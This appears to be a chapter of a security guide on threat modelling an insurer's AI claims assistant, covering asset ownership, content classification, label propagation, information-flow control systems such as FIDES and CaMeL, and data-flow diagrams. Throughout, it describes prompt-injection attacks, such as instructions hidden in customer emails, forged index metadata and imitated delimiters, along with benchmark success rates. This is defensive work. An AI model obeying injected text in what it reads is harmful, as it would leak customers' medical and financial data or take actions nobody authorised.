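Embeddings made from several departments' files, for example, may have no clear owner. Suppose the insurer added complaints and legal letters to its index of claims files. Three departments would own the documents and the search team would run the index, but nobody would have authority over the combined index or be responsible for removing a letter's text from it when the legal department restricts the letter. The insurer could avoid this by keeping a separate index for each department. If it needs a combined index, one person can own it, provided every passage keeps the access rules of its source document.

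Prompt templates tend to spread informally. Someone writes a template for summarising letters, and four other teams start using it. The author later edits the template to make the summaries shorter, and another team's summaries no longer include payment deadlines. An audit log would show who made the change, but not whether that person had the authority to make it for everyone. The author is a reasonable default owner, as long as the inventory lists the other teams so the author knows whom to consult.

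An agent's credentials often belong to a software account rather than a person. A developer may create the account to get a first version working and then change jobs. The New York regulation requires firms to end people's access promptly when they leave, but the software account stays and its credentials keep working. The best owner for a credential is usually whoever owns the data or service it gives access to, because that person can judge how much access the agent needs.

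Logs held by a monitoring supplier can have no clear owner. The insurer may assume that the supplier decides how long to keep them, while the supplier waits for instructions and applies its standard setting. The supplier can look after the logs, but it can't accept a risk to the insurer's customers on the insurer's behalf. Similarly, under New York DFS rules, a firm whose chief information security officer works for an outside provider remains responsible for compliance and must designate one of its own senior staff to direct and oversee the provider.

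### Why owners come before threats

Ownership matters when a team has to judge how serious a threat is or decide to accept it. The team can look for threats without knowing who owns anything. A developer who finds an SQL injection flaw should fix it, and doesn't need the head of claims to agree.

Suppose tests show that one in 2,000 of an AI assistant's answers includes a detail from another customer's file. The developers can reduce the rate by making the assistant slower, but they can't get it to zero. Someone has to judge how harmful such a disclosure would be, which is a question of classification, and then whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Without an owner, the developers will probably make both decisions themselves by releasing the assistant, or leave the problem on a list indefinitely.

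Published guidance doesn't settle whether to assign owners before looking for threats. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a "bare minimum start" in which an organisation lists its uses of AI, then does a risk analysis to identify threats, controls and who is responsible for them. ISO/IEC 27001 requires both asset owners and risk owners, but states that the order of its requirements does not imply the order in which to implement them.

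The reasons for naming owners first are mostly practical. The head of claims knows which files contain medical reports or details of suspected fraud, but the developers may not, so they could easily miss the worst consequences of a leak. Managers are also more likely to agree to own an asset before anyone has found a problem with it. Afterwards, they may feel they are being asked to take the blame. The analysis will still uncover unlisted assets, and the team will need to find owners for those too.

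Assigning an owner to an asset only works if the owner has real authority over it. One way to check is to have the owner make a small decision, such as withdrawing one team's access to an index, and see whether the custodian carries it out.

### A minimum version for small teams

A team of four with a prototype can assign owners without much delay to its search for threats, because it doesn't need a department head to agree to every entry. The team makes one person accountable for the whole assistant, and that person owns anything nobody else claims. Other assets get provisional owners, usually whoever can grant access to them today. The team also sets a date to review the list, no later than the day it adds real customer data. For an inventory of fifteen entries, this probably takes less than an hour.

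This version is weak because the person who can grant access today is often a developer, who would benefit from looser rules. Under ISO/IEC 27001, organisations should separate conflicting duties, which is difficult with four people. A workable compromise is to let provisional owners tighten access on their own authority, but require the accountable person's agreement before anyone accepts a serious risk or sends data to another company.

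### Owners for the claims assistant

The insurer is large enough to do more than the minimum. Its operations director is accountable for the assistant and appoints the other owners.

| Asset | Owner | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Assistant's product manager | Application team |
| Saved conversations | Head of claims | Application team |
| Policy documents | Head of underwriting | Document library team |
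| Claims files | Head of claims | Claims systems team |
| Index of policy documents | Head of underwriting | Search team |
| Index of claims files | Head of claims | Search team |
| Assembled context | Head of claims | Application team, then model supplier |
| Credential for editing claims | Head of claims | IT security team |
| Credential for sending email | Head of customer service | IT security team |
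| Claim records | Head of claims | Claims systems team |
| Emails to customers | Head of customer service | Email team |
| Test questions and results | Assistant's product manager | Application team |
| Conversations at the monitoring service | Head of claims (disputed) | Monitoring company |
| Prompts and answers that the supplier keeps | Head of claims | Model supplier |
| Hosted model | Assistant's product manager | Model supplier |

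The head of claims owns eight of the fifteen entries because customers' claims details appear in many places. A deputy can handle routine requests for access, but only the head of claims should accept a serious risk. The product manager owns the entry for the hosted model. This role has no control over the model's internals, but it decides which version the insurer uses and whether a new one is safe enough to adopt.

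Two managers disagree about who should own the copy of conversations held by the monitoring service. The engineering manager signed the contract with the monitoring company, uses the copies to find faults, and expected to own them. The head of claims objected that they contain details of customers' injuries and bank accounts. Both managers have a legitimate interest, so the operations director considers who has the authority to make an owner's decisions. The engineering manager can judge which records are useful for finding faults, but has no authority to decide how widely to share customers' medical details.

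The operations director therefore makes the head of claims the owner. The engineering manager continues to run the service and deal with the monitoring company. The head of claims must consult the engineering manager before changing what data the service collects or how long it keeps that data. The inventory records the decision, the reasons and a review date shortly before the monitoring contract is due for renewal, when the insurer will have the most influence over its terms.

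## Classifying content and carrying labels through the system

An owner usually classifies an asset before making any other decision about it, because access, retention and acceptable risk all depend on the classification. Classification is based on how much harm could result, not how likely that harm is, so the head of claims can classify a medical report before anyone has found a way for it to leak.

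### Judging harm with FIPS 199

US federal agencies classify most of their information under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. For each type of information, an agency separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, such as a minor financial loss, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life. Confidentiality can also be rated "not applicable" for information that anyone may read.

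The agency writes the result as a triple. NIST's example for a police force's investigative files, where SC stands for security category, is:

SC investigative information = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

The three values often differ. Public information on an agency's website gets "not applicable" for confidentiality but moderate for integrity, since a false version could mislead its readers.

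A whole system also gets a triple. For each of the three properties, it takes the highest value of any information it holds, which NIST calls the high water mark. This value is a minimum, and people can raise it. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings (not applicable, high, high) and routine administrative information (low, low, low), so the system starts at (low, high, high). The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an outsider who learned how the system itself worked could do more harm than the ratings for either type of information reflect.

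Of the insurer's four confidentiality levels, public corresponds to "not applicable", internal to low, confidential to moderate and restricted to high. A customer's address and bank details are confidential, while a medical report or a note about suspected fraud is restricted. The insurer has no label for availability, because a document's availability doesn't move with it. The team that plans backups needs that value, but it isn't needed for assembling a prompt.

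The claims assistant as a whole is classified as restricted under the high water mark. That helps the insurer decide how strongly to protect its servers, but the content itself needs labels so that the application can check whether a particular passage may go into a particular email.

ISO/IEC 27002 has one control for classifying information and another for labelling it. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 5.12 Classification of Information Explained* advises reviewing classifications at least once a year because sensitivity changes. ISMS.online warns that people will ignore labels unless they are easy to recognise and manage. The insurer can't rely on people to label each of the thousands of passages its assistant handles, so its software should copy each source document's label to every passage from that document when it builds the index.

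### Combining labels in a single prompt

A prompt mixes content with different labels, so the application needs a rule for labelling the mixture. The rule for confidentiality comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Here, a lattice is a set of classes in which any two have a single lowest class that is at least as high as both, and anything derived from content in the two belongs in that class. When the classes are ranked in a single order, as the insurer's are, that class is the higher of the two.

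Denning justified the rule with simple arithmetic. Suppose a program may not copy the secret number *a* into a public file, but may write *a + b* there. Someone could then publish *a* by setting *b* to zero. A system that forbids copying *a* must therefore also forbid writing *a + b*.

Integrity works the other way round, because a mixture is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. This is the rule of the Biba model, another product of 1970s computer security. For pieces with confidentiality levels *c₁* to *cₙ* and integrity levels *t₁* to *tₙ*, the two rules are:

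- confidentiality of the mixture = max(*c₁*, …, *cₙ*)
- integrity of the mixture = min(*t₁*, …, *tₙ*)

Ray (2018), in lecture slides for a course at Colorado State University, explains why one label can't cover both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality rules let information move only towards higher levels, and integrity rules let it move only towards lower ones, so if both used the same scale, nothing could move between levels.

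The integrity rule is consistent with FIPS 199, which gives a system the highest integrity value among its contents, because the two values measure different things. In FIPS 199, integrity is the harm a bad change would cause. The insurer's trusted and untrusted labels record whether content comes from a source the insurer is willing to let influence its actions. Claim records need strong protection from bad changes, so untrusted text shouldn't be able to alter them.

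Suppose a handler asks the claims assistant whether an injury policy covers physiotherapy and how to answer the customer's latest email. The application assembles four pieces of content.

| Piece of the context | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Internal | Trusted |
| Handler's question | Internal | Trusted |
| Report in the claims file by the insurer's own medical adviser | Restricted | Trusted |
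| Customer's email | Confidential | Untrusted |
| **Whole context** | **Restricted** | **Untrusted** |

The combined context is both restricted and untrusted, although none of its four pieces is both. The email could contain an injected instruction, which could make the assistant reveal the medical report only when the application puts the two documents together. Because the whole context is labelled restricted and untrusted, the answer should go only to places approved for restricted content, and the model shouldn't edit a record or send an email without a further check.

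Levels alone can't keep customers' information separate. Medical reports about two customers are both restricted, so a check based only on level would allow one customer's report into a letter to the other. Denning's model can handle this by using sets instead of ranked levels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each document with the people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both. The insurer gets the same effect by recording each passage's claim alongside its level and checking who may see that claim.

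### Labels on summaries, embeddings and memory

A model's output depends on its whole context, so by default the output takes the context's label. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, applies this rule even to a model that has no tools and only reads untrusted text. Otherwise an attacker could get untrusted text treated as trusted by having a model rewrite it. For example, a summary of a stranger's letter is still untrusted, even if it is fluent and sounds official.

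The same reasoning covers the rest of the assistant's derived content:

- **Summaries** of a medical report stay restricted, even if they appear to leave out the diagnosis. Someone has to check before lowering the label.
- **Embeddings** take the label of the passage they represent, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from them.
- **Memory** needs its label stored with it. Otherwise a claim from a customer's email may later pass for one of the insurer's own facts.
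- **Answers and tool requests** take the label of everything the model had read when it produced them. This includes the customer's email even if the answer never mentions it.
- **Fine-tuned models**, which a company has trained further on its own data, take the combined label of that data. A model trained on claims files would be restricted and, because customers wrote some of what it learned from, untrusted.

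The entry for fine-tuned models means that every answer from such a model would start out restricted and untrusted, even one about office hours. The insurer could avoid this by leaving the claims files out of training and supplying them through retrieval, where each passage keeps its own label.

### When someone may lower a label

Combined labels only become stricter, so any useful system needs a way to relax them. Declassification lowers the confidentiality level, and endorsement marks untrusted content as trusted. Only the owner, or someone following a rule the owner has approved, should make either decision. The model should not be able to make them, because an attacker could then use an injected instruction to get it to do so.

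A label should be lowered when the reason for it no longer applies. A planned change to policy terms may be confidential until the insurer announces it and public afterwards. *Guidance 1.7*, the UK government's answers to common questions about its own classification scheme, makes the creator of a document responsible for reclassifying it when circumstances change. The creator should also tell recipients about the lower classification unless a clear marking or written instructions already show it.

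Owners can approve standing rules for routine cases. For example, the head of claims might classify a monthly count of burst-pipe claims as internal if it covers at least twenty customers, even though the software calculates it from restricted files. A rule that "summaries without names are internal" would be less safe, because a summary that mentions a rare injury and a small town can identify someone.

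Endorsement can save people a lot of work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user reads and endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten; otherwise, the user has to approve each action separately. But a user who misses a hidden eleventh instruction has endorsed that too. A handler at the insurer should therefore endorse the smallest useful piece, such as the new address in a customer's letter, rather than the whole letter.

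Kolluri and colleagues chose not to give their agent a matching option to declassify data. Whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so they have the user approve each release. For instance, the handler may approve sending a medical letter to the customer it concerns, but the letter stays just as restricted for everyone else.

Another safeguard is to let software release information automatically only when nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification. If a handler asks the model to send a customer a letter, and the model has read only trusted material, the release is probably what the handler wanted. Once the model has read an outside email, the request to send might have come from that email.

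### Permission to read and permission to send

The handler's permission to open the medical report doesn't by itself allow the insurer's software to send it to the company hosting the model. Denning made the general point in 1976 that most access controls govern who can open something directly, but not where the information goes next.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an office assistant. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Alex may read both emails, so the agent may read them on Alex's behalf, but Marco isn't entitled to the figures yet. Priya's email is labelled {Alex, Priya} and Marco's is labelled {Alex, Marco}, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software automatically stops the agent from sending that reply to Marco, even though no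 attacker is involved.

A model supplier also receives content, as do a company that turns passages into embeddings and the insurer's monitoring service. These recipients are less visible than Marco because the handler never types their addresses. The owner of the content should set a maximum classification level for each one after finding out what it keeps, for how long, who can see it, and whether it uses the data to train models.

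The application can then compare the context's label with the recipient's maximum before sending anything. If the supplier's maximum were confidential, the application couldn't send the physiotherapy question with the medical report attached. The insurer could remove the report, use a model on its own computers for such cases, or negotiate terms that let the head of claims raise the supplier's maximum.

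The claims assistant fails this test because nobody with authority over customers' medical details has approved sending restricted conversations to the monitoring company. The head of claims now has to decide whether the copying can continue.

### How secret should the system prompt be?

The system prompt is a good test of a classification scheme because developers tend to treat it as a secret, but users keep finding ways to make assistants repeat it. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications included System Prompt Leakage. OWASP published a new edition on 4 August 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. The new edition renames the entry Hidden Context Exposure, and Invicti, a security software company, notes that it now covers any hidden operational context.

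Hidden context includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved passages. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. Exposure does serious damage when the text contains passwords, access rules or other details that help an attacker.

If the system prompt contained the password for the claims database, the prompt would have to be classified as restricted, and the insurer would be relying on the model not to reveal the password to users. The password belongs in the application's secret store, where the software can use it without showing it to the model. Relying on the prompt to enforce a rule such as "approve claims under £500 without review" is a different mistake. A fraudster who learns the limit can claim £499, and one who gets the model to ignore it can claim more. Ordinary code should enforce the limit, and the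 insurer can then decide separately whether the number needs to be secret.

The insurer can imagine the whole prompt on a public website and list what it would have to change that day. Anything on that list should move out of the prompt. The rest is mostly advice on tone and instructions to rely on the policy wording, so disclosing it would do limited harm and "internal" is a fair label. Costa and colleagues go further and treat system prompts as public by default.

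The prompt needs a separate integrity label because someone who can rewrite it can change every answer, as could have happened with McKinsey's assistant. In FIPS 199 notation, the insurer's prompt might be {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}. The insurer should put less effort into hiding the prompt and more into controlling who can edit it.

### Enforcing labels while an agent runs

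Labels have little effect unless software acts on them. Two research designs from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, enforce labels for agents. Both keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. They also check labels in ordinary code before running a tool, so the check doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

FIDES works as follows on a request to summarise a customer's email and send the summary to a colleague.

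1. A tool fetches the email. Its text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in memory and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1".
2. The planning model asks a second model to summarise "email 1". This quarantined model can read the text but has no tools.
3. FIDES stores the summary under another name, with the label it inherited from the email.
4. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to the colleague. It has never read the email, so nothing in the email can have changed the recipient or the choice of tool.
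5. FIDES checks the labels and either sends the message or blocks it.

Sometimes the planning model needs the email's contents to choose an action. It can open the stored text, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES can instead have the quarantined model answer only yes or no, or choose from a short list. A policy can accept such an answer because it carries too little information to contain an instruction, though an attacker might still be able to change a "no" to a "yes".

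CaMeL is stricter about planning. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a program from the user's request, a quarantined model handles untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from. The plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out a request like "read this email and do whatever it needs".

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attackers' instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. FIDES without its label checks still allowed 21. With the checks on, they found none, after excluding three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had wrongly counted as successful. Without attacks, the agents completed the following percentages of tasks.

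| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context recovered much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where many tools were allowed to run on untrusted content anyway. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what a prompt injection looks like. Others occurred because GPT-4o lost track of the stored names. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion in travel from 41% to 68%, so newer models would probably do better still.

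Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks with security policies on. A similar system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 completed tasks to 8 when its policies were switched on. The lower figures seem more relevant to the insurer, because both messaging tasks and claims work involve passing outsiders' text to other people.

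Kolluri and colleagues, mostly from the same Microsoft group as FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair. An ordinary agent's score assumes it can act freely, but in practice companies make a person approve its important actions. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions the checks would block. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). It also stopped every attack in WASP, a set of tests for agents that use websites, although the only legitimate tasks there were posting a comment or voting for a post.

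Two other systems suggest that the choice of policy matters as much as the mechanism that enforces it. TACIT, from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), blocked all but one AgentDojo injection while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran two policies on AgentDojo's standard agent. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's label policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both. The 33.2% figure is for FIDES's policy without its method of hiding untrusted text, so it doesn't measure FIDES as a whole.

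These results don't guarantee that an agent's answers are correct. In step 2 above, the customer's email could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and FIDES would deliver it to the colleague. Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the assistant notifies a specialist team only when a file mentions a brain injury, anyone who sees the notification can infer that the file mentions one, whatever the message contains. Denning called this an implicit flow, and FIDES doesn't prevent it. FIDES and PRUDENTIA also assume that users, system prompts and tool descriptions are honest.

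In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The insurer could try it, but would still have to supply the labels and decide which tools may run on untrusted content.

### Where labelling fails

The most common complaint about these systems is that labels keep getting stricter. Once the assistant has read one customer's email, the whole conversation is labelled untrusted, and after one medical report it is also labelled restricted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end point "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. People then start approving every exception without reading it.

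The easiest remedy is to put less into the context. If the physiotherapy question depends only on the policy wording, the application shouldn't retrieve the medical report. Starting a new conversation for each claim also stops labels from one claim affecting the next. More ambitious methods try to work out which inputs influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe one that identifies the relevant messages and has the model answer again using only those, so the new answer can carry a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each source. That would reduce false alarms, but an estimate can't offer the same guarantee as a fixed rule. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists finding principled ways to relax labels as an open problem.

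Missing labels cause the opposite problem. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the company's framework treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. If a developer added a tool for reading customers' letters and forgot the label, the checks would let an injected instruction through. Microsoft has asked developers whether to make such results untrusted by default. For the insurer, restricted and untrusted is the better default. A forgotten label would then block legitimate work, which someone would report, whereas a permissive default could fail unnoticed for months.

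Free text is harder because it can be mislabelled even when nobody forgets a step. The application marks whatever a handler types as internal and trusted. If a handler pastes a customer's entire letter into the question box, including an account of an operation and perhaps a hidden instruction, that label is wrong about both sensitivity and trust. A separate box for pasted material would help, as would treating long pasted passages as untrusted.

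Companies often use automatic classifiers to find sensitive text that has no label. The simplest ones look for patterns such as account numbers. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that these miss paraphrases such as "the customer can no longer walk unaided", which is health information but contains no pattern to match. Tools that compare the overall meaning of two texts have trouble with short or rearranged extracts. A language model can recognise more of these cases, but it can also make mistakes, which an attacker may be able to cause.

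Even a fairly accurate classifier will wrongly restrict many passages when most of the text isn't sensitive. Imagine that 5,000 of the insurer's 100,000 passages contain health information, and that a classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It would miss 250 sensitive passages and restrict 4,750 harmless ones, which would be half of all the passages it restricted. The insurer should measure both error rates on its own claims files, because letters about injuries differ from the text that suppliers use in their tests. It should also let a classifier raise labels but never lower them, so that a mistake can cause inconvenience but can't expose a document that already had the right label.

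### Classifications for the claims assistant

The owners can now fill in the last column of the inventory. If an entry contains many items, its label is the default for those items, but individual items may have a lower one.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Internal | Trusted | They contain no secrets, but changing them changes every answer |
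| Saved conversations | Restricted | Untrusted | They can quote medical reports and customers' emails |
| Policy documents | Public | Trusted | The insurer publishes its policy wording |
| Claims files | Restricted | Untrusted | Outsiders write much of the content; staff reports are trusted |
| Index of policy documents | Public | Trusted | It inherits the documents' label |
| Index of claims files | Restricted | Untrusted | Each passage inherits its document's label |
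| Assembled context | Restricted | Untrusted | This is the worst case; the application works out each one |
| Credential for editing claims | Restricted | Trusted | It gives access to restricted records |
| Credential for sending email | Restricted | Trusted | It allows messages in the insurer's name |
| Claim records | Restricted | Trusted | Payments depend on them, so a handler must check the assistant's edits |
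| Emails to customers | Restricted | Trusted | They may discuss injuries, and customers act on them |
| Test questions and results | Confidential | Trusted | They would help an attacker |
| Conversations at the monitoring service | Restricted | Untrusted | Copying a conversation doesn't change its label |
| Prompts and answers that the supplier keeps | Restricted | Untrusted | They are copies of the context and the output |
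| Hosted model | Not applicable | Trusted | The supplier keeps the weights, but the insurer relies on the version it chose |

The credentials need as much protection as the most sensitive information in the system, following the FIPS 199 rule for password files. Claim records and emails to customers have to stay trusted even though the assistant drafts them from untrusted material. The combining rules alone don't allow that, so a person has to check each edit or message before it takes effect. With 200 staff using the assistant, that is a lot of checking, so the insurer will want to reserve it for actions that could do serious harm.

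## Drawing data flows when text can act as instructions

The labels record how much harm each piece of the insurer's content could do and how far to trust it, but not which pieces can end up in the same prompt or leave the company together. A data-flow diagram can show that, though the standard notation predates language models and needs a few changes.

### What an ordinary diagram takes for granted

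Tufts University's threat modelling guide recommends labelling every arrow with the type of data and the transfer protocol. Where data crosses a trust boundary, the receiving side may need to check or block it. This advice suits the college library's website. It depends on three assumptions that people rarely write down because ordinary software mostly satisfies them.

One assumption behind ordinary data flow diagrams is that every process follows fixed code. The library's search page treats the same title the same way each time, so a reader knows what happens inside a circle marked "search". A language model can give different outputs for the same input. Microsoft therefore advises teams to consider a range of likely behaviour, including rare and severe failures, instead of a single path. The arrows leaving the model on the diagram have to show everything the application would accept from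 it, including output the designers don't expect.

Another assumption is that data can't act as instructions. SQL injection breaks this assumption, but only because of a programming mistake with a known fix, which is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

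The last assumption is that the designers know the flows in advance. An agent's model picks tools while it runs, so nobody can predict which trust boundaries a particular request will cross, but a team can still draw all of them. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, go a little too far when they conclude that an agent's trust boundaries are "dynamic and defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". In their example, one message might lead an agent to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results elsewhere. Each action crosses a boundary that existed before the user sent the message.

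### Changes to the notation

The most useful change is to draw context assembly as a separate process from the model and the rest of the application. A single circle marked "AI assistant" hides the point where a stranger's letter is combined with the system prompt. Drawing context assembly separately gives each source its own arrow, so the team can ask who can write to that source. Microsoft reports that many teams see more failures in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries, and context assembly is one of those gaps.

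Splitting the assistant up also lets each part be drawn as one type of element. An agent as a whole fits no single type because it is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, as the security consultancy Bishop Fox points out in *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*. The reference diagram in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) has separate elements for the application, the model, the tools, long-term memory and the database used for retrieval. If a supplier hosts the model, as at the insurer, the model is an external entity and is drawn as a rectangle.

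Each arrow then needs a mark showing whether the designers intend it to carry data, instructions or actions. They intend a customer's letter as data, but the model may treat it as an instruction once it enters the context. The insurer marks such flows "data that can instruct". Tool results and saved conversations get the same mark if they may contain outside text.

Some of an assistant's stores are easy to leave off the diagram. Saved conversations form a loop, since the application writes them after one request and puts them into the context of the next. The search indexes are separate stores from the documents. The supplier's logs belong on the diagram too, on the supplier's side of the boundary. OWASP warns that when a supplier offers a "private instance", only the interface through which customers send requests may be private, not the model behind it. The insurer should draw the model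 and its logs as shared with other customers until it has checked.

The arrows also carry the labels from the classification scheme. Most labels come from the inventory, but the label on the arrow from context assembly to the model comes from the rules for combining labels.

The remaining change is to avoid drawing a trust boundary inside the context, between the system prompt and the retrieved text. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the NCSC says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two. Developers often put markers around the retrieved text and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model does not enforce that separation.

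Markers do help. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' emails into its context. It ran on a small model, Llama-3-8b. They tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they put markers around each email and stripped formatting code from retrieved documents, 15% did. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the rate fell from 75% to 10%. A newer model might do better, but an attacker who learns about the markers can write text that imitates them. *STRIDE-AI* tags places like this as "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries". The insurer would do well to reserve the dotted line for boundaries that ordinary code enforces, and to note "markers" beside the arrow.

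The NCSC advises against treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a confused deputy, a program with more privileges than the person who gets it to act. A programmer can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. The checks therefore belong in ordinary code outside the model, applied before content enters the context, before a tool runs, and before an answer is displayed. FIDES and CaMeL are elaborate versions of this arrangement.

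### The boundary at each stage of retrieval

A single arrow from "documents" to "context" would hide several of these checks. OWASP divides retrieval into five stages, each with its own trust boundary. The table applies these stages to the insurer's claims files.

| Stage | What happens | Boundary | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Letters, reports and emails arrive in the claims files | Outside world to insurer | Record who sent each item and label it untrusted unless staff wrote it |
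| Indexing | Software splits documents into passages and stores them with embeddings | Claims system to search service | Let only the indexing software write to the index, and copy labels automatically |
| Retrieval | The search service finds passages that match a question | Search service's access to handler's access | Return only passages from claims that the handler may open |
| Augmentation | The application puts the passages into the context | Labelled pieces to one mixed text | Work out the combined label and record which passages went in |
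| Generation | The model produces an answer or a tool request | Insurer to supplier, and back | Compare the label with the supplier's maximum, and treat the output as untrusted |

Anyone who can send the insurer a letter can put text into the index at the ingestion boundary, and a handler's question may bring that text into the model's context months later.

The indexing stage holds each passage and information about it. OWASP notes that an attacker can forge a source or a date to change how much weight a passage gets. At the insurer, someone who changed "customer" to "medical adviser" in the index would also change the passage's integrity label from untrusted to trusted, and the later checks would let the passage through.

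In the retrieval stage, the search service is the confused deputy, because its account can read every claims file. Filtering passages after the model has read them is too late, so the filter has to run inside the search.

Augmentation is the last point at which the pieces of the prompt are separate. OWASP advises keeping a record of which passages, from which documents, contributed to each answer. Without that record, nobody can find out afterwards whether a poisoned or outdated document affected a particular claim.

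The model's output may contain links, formatting or code copied from a retrieved document. Any software that displays or runs that output should treat it as untrusted, just like text typed by a stranger on a public website.

### The claims assistant's diagram

The full diagram has four kinds of external entity: claims handlers, people who write to the insurer, the model supplier and the monitoring company. Its main processes are the indexing software, context assembly and a tool gateway. The gateway is ordinary code that carries out or rejects the model's tool requests. Trust boundaries separate the insurer from each outside party, and another surrounds the tool gateway, because everything that reaches it comes from a model that has read untrusted text.

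| Flow | Carries | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' letters to claims files | Data that can instruct | Up to restricted, untrusted | Sender recorded |
| Claims files to their index | Data that can instruct | Restricted, untrusted | Only indexing software writes |
| Handler's question to context assembly | Instructions | Internal, trusted | Login |
| System prompt and tool descriptions to context assembly | Instructions | Internal, trusted | Product manager approves changes |
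| Index of policy documents to context assembly | Data | Public, trusted | Only indexing software writes |
| Index of claims files to context assembly | Data that can instruct | Restricted, untrusted | Handler's access to the claim |
| Saved conversations to context assembly | Data that can instruct | Restricted, untrusted | Same handler and same claim |
| Context assembly to supplier's model | Data and instructions, mixed | Restricted, untrusted | Supplier's maximum level |
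| Supplier's model to supplier's logs | Data | Restricted, untrusted | Contract only |
| Model's tool requests to tool gateway | Requests for actions | Restricted, untrusted | Permissions in code |
| Tool gateway to claim records | Actions | Restricted, trusted after approval | Handler approves the edit |
| Tool gateway to email system | Actions | Restricted, trusted after approval | Handler approves the message |
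| Model's answer to handler's screen | Data | Restricted, untrusted | None yet |
| Application to monitoring service | Data | Restricted, untrusted | None yet |

The labels on flows from the model show the worst case. The last column already shows two gaps. The head of claims knew about the monitoring service, but nobody had considered that the handler's screen needed a check.

### Searching for the lethal trifecta

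In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. He lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

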